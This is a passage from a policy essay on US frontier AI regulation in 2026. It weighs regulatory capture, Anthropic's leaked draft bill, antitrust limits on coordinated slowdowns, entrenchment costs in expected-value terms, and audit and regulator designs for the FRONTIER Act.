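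The theory fits some rules much better than others. The Board decided who could enter the market and what they could charge, whereas disclosure laws and audits do neither. A power to block models is closer to the Board's powers, because officials could use it against a newcomer, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry is closer still. Large AI companies also disagree about what they want, which suggests that regulation does not obviously benefit them all. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry-run regulator, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

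Anthropic's draft bill is the clearest evidence of what a leading developer asks for in private. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026, after Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

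The draft bill leaves evaluators unlicensed and includes a blocking power that is hard to use. These features undermine the charge that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals with regulation, but they support the charge that it wants to look regulated while keeping its freedom. They also have innocent explanations. A requirement to go to court protects every developer from political abuse, and the lack of licensing makes it easier to become an evaluator. Legislators need not decide which explanation is right before restoring the licensing requirement.

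ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal legislation. It also finds that each has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no law or proposal would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. These findings too suggest that companies are more likely to seek weak rules than impossibly strict ones.

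### Motives and merits

Much of the argument in 2026 has been about whether Amodei is sincere. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his proposals would bring new accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), says Amodei is worried about the danger, but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. However, Anthropic has since postponed a training run without waiting for its rivals.

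A company's motives for proposing oversight do not determine whether that oversight would reduce risk. Anthropic might ask for outside testing whether it was sincere or cynical, so the request is weak evidence of its motives. The economist Bruce Yandle made a similar point with his story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. Whether the bans reduced drinking did not depend on the bootleggers' motives.

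A backer's interests still help show where a bill may be flawed. If a company helped write a bill, legislators should check the exemptions, the choice of auditor and the override of state law with particular care. They should also ask what the backer left out. Erickson noticed that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability, which would be expensive for Anthropic. By November Amodei was arguing that compliance with AI laws should not shield a company from liability, so that criticism is now much weaker.

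Some critics want regulation but object to the companies' part in designing it. In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing, promote competition and protect data. They think laws covering a few frontier companies may be necessary now but cannot deal with the power that large technology firms hold over cloud computing, search and app stores.

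Ramzanali and Lenhart are also skeptical of Hassabis's proposal, which is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a body that American stockbrokers run and fund. FINRA enforces federal law under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. They cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that supervision, and expects an AI version without government supervision to be weaker. An industry-run body would also give established companies a say in the rules their future competitors must follow.

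The libertarian Cato Institute worries more about the burden of regulation than about who writes it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) thinks the threat of a presidential veto could push the new Congress toward light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londoño argues that a federal law should replace state laws because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

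A patchwork of state laws multiplies fixed compliance costs. If complying with each of ten state laws cost $2 million, the total would be $20 million, and a single federal law might cost a tenth of that. But California and New York exempt small companies from most duties and impose similar requirements on large ones, so a single federal law on frontier safety would currently save only a modest amount, mainly for the largest firms. The case for a single law is stronger for rules on the use of AI, which apply to far more businesses.

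### Antitrust law and pacing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly may well violate this law. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they had made such an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The next day an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The consumers do not allege that the companies' safety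 concerns are fake.

Sincerity might not help the companies much. In the 1970s an association of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

An agreement to slow AI development can both reduce risk and work like a cartel. Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on improving their models and all agree to spend a quarter less. Together they save $20 billion a year, and none loses customers, because no rival has anything better to offer. The slower pace may well make AI safer, but the companies would profit from it even if it didn't.

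AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. David Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel", Erickson's column reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

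Lawyers who have studied the question think existing law allows a good deal of cooperation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that policymakers already have the tools to relieve developers' fear of liability. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that companies have more freedom than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Justice Department, for example, can review a joint project in advance and say whether it would sue. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a pause.

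Companies can probably share test methods and warn each other of flaws without an antitrust exemption, but an agreement on the speed of development is legally dangerous. This problem largely disappears if the government sets the limit, because a law that binds each company separately does not require the companies to agree on anything. The antitrust objection is therefore strong against voluntary pacing but weak against external oversight. Antitrust concerns even favor oversight, since a public agency can publish its reasons and has no profits to protect. If Congress did grant a waiver, it could cover only named safety subjects, exclude prices and customers, require an official to attend the discussions, and expire after a year or two.

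### Entrenchment in the expected-value sum

The AI industry would be concentrated even without oversight, because training a leading model costs so much. Only the extra concentration that a rule causes counts against that rule.

Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on frontier AI, and weaker competition raises prices by 2%. They pay about $4 billion more, but most of that is a transfer to the companies' owners. If customers also buy 2% less, the net loss to society is only about $40 million. A loss of innovation could matter far more. If AI is worth $1 trillion a year to its users and weaker competition makes it 0.5% less useful, they lose $5 billion a year, or $50 billion over a decade.

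To make up for that $50 billion, oversight would have to lower the chance of every American dying by about 1 in 68,000. If the worst plausible harm were a $300 billion cyber disaster, oversight would have to lower its probability by about 17 percentage points. People who think AI could cause only limited damage therefore have good reason to worry about entrenchment, while people who fear extinction can treat higher prices and slower innovation as minor.

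Concentrated power is harder for them to dismiss. A company that had no serious competitor and controlled the most capable AI might be able to dominate a government. If that permanently ended self-government, and the loss were as bad as the death of every American, raising the probability of this outcome by 1 in 10,000 would do $340 billion of expected harm, nearly seven times the loss from slower innovation.

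Entrenchment might also make firms race less, since in most of the race models adding competitors makes each one take more risks. If it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, that would cancel the $340 billion. Nobody knows which effect is larger. But this is a poor argument for entrenchment, because a common safety rule can slow the race without removing competitors or leaving one company in charge.

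Capture can cost much more by weakening oversight than by raising prices. Suppose a good law would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans. If the industry's influence halves that reduction, the public loses $1.7 trillion, or 34 times the $50 billion lost to weaker innovation. Critics of capture mostly warn about rules that keep competitors out, but on these numbers they should worry at least as much about rules that are too weak.

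### Designs that reduce the cost

Size tiers remove most of the burden on small companies, particularly if the duties phase in and depend on spending as well as revenue. Exempt companies should also be able to volunteer for an affordable audit, so that they can still sell to customers who insist on one. This matters even more under a system like the one Ball proposes, in which certification brings protection from lawsuits, because large companies would be the only ones protected if no one else could afford certification.

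Public funding could pay for those audits. At $20 million for each of ten challengers, this would cost $200 million a year, or $2 billion over a decade, compared with the $50 billion loss in the example. The FRONTIER Act provides no such funding, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the act gives no money even to the office that would run the system.

Licensing several auditors keeps fees down and prevents any one of them from becoming a gatekeeper. It would also answer Sacks's complaint, which Erickson quotes, that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives another reason to license private verifiers instead of relying on a government laboratory. Nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough to call it safe, and a paid profession would attract people to work that a few small groups now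 do with whatever access they can negotiate.

Competing auditors may also try to win business by being lenient. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy on 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Measuring smoke is far easier than judging an AI model, so rechecking might work less well for AI, but random assignment and central payment should still work.

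The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose and pay their own auditors, but it tries to protect auditors' independence in other ways. Auditors and developers could hold no financial interest in each other, and auditors would have to disclose their funding. An auditor would also lose its license if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. Credit rating agencies had much less to lose when they were wrong about mortgages.

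Limits on influence matter for the regulator too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official in charge, who would need no Senate confirmation and have no fixed term, so a company would need to win over only one or two people. Congress could instead give the official a fixed term, publish meetings with companies, make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry, and reserve seats on expert panels for challengers, open-weight developers and customers. Informal arrangements are even worse for newcomers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the restriction ended within weeks through informal negotiation. A startup without lobbyists in Washington would probably have waited longer.
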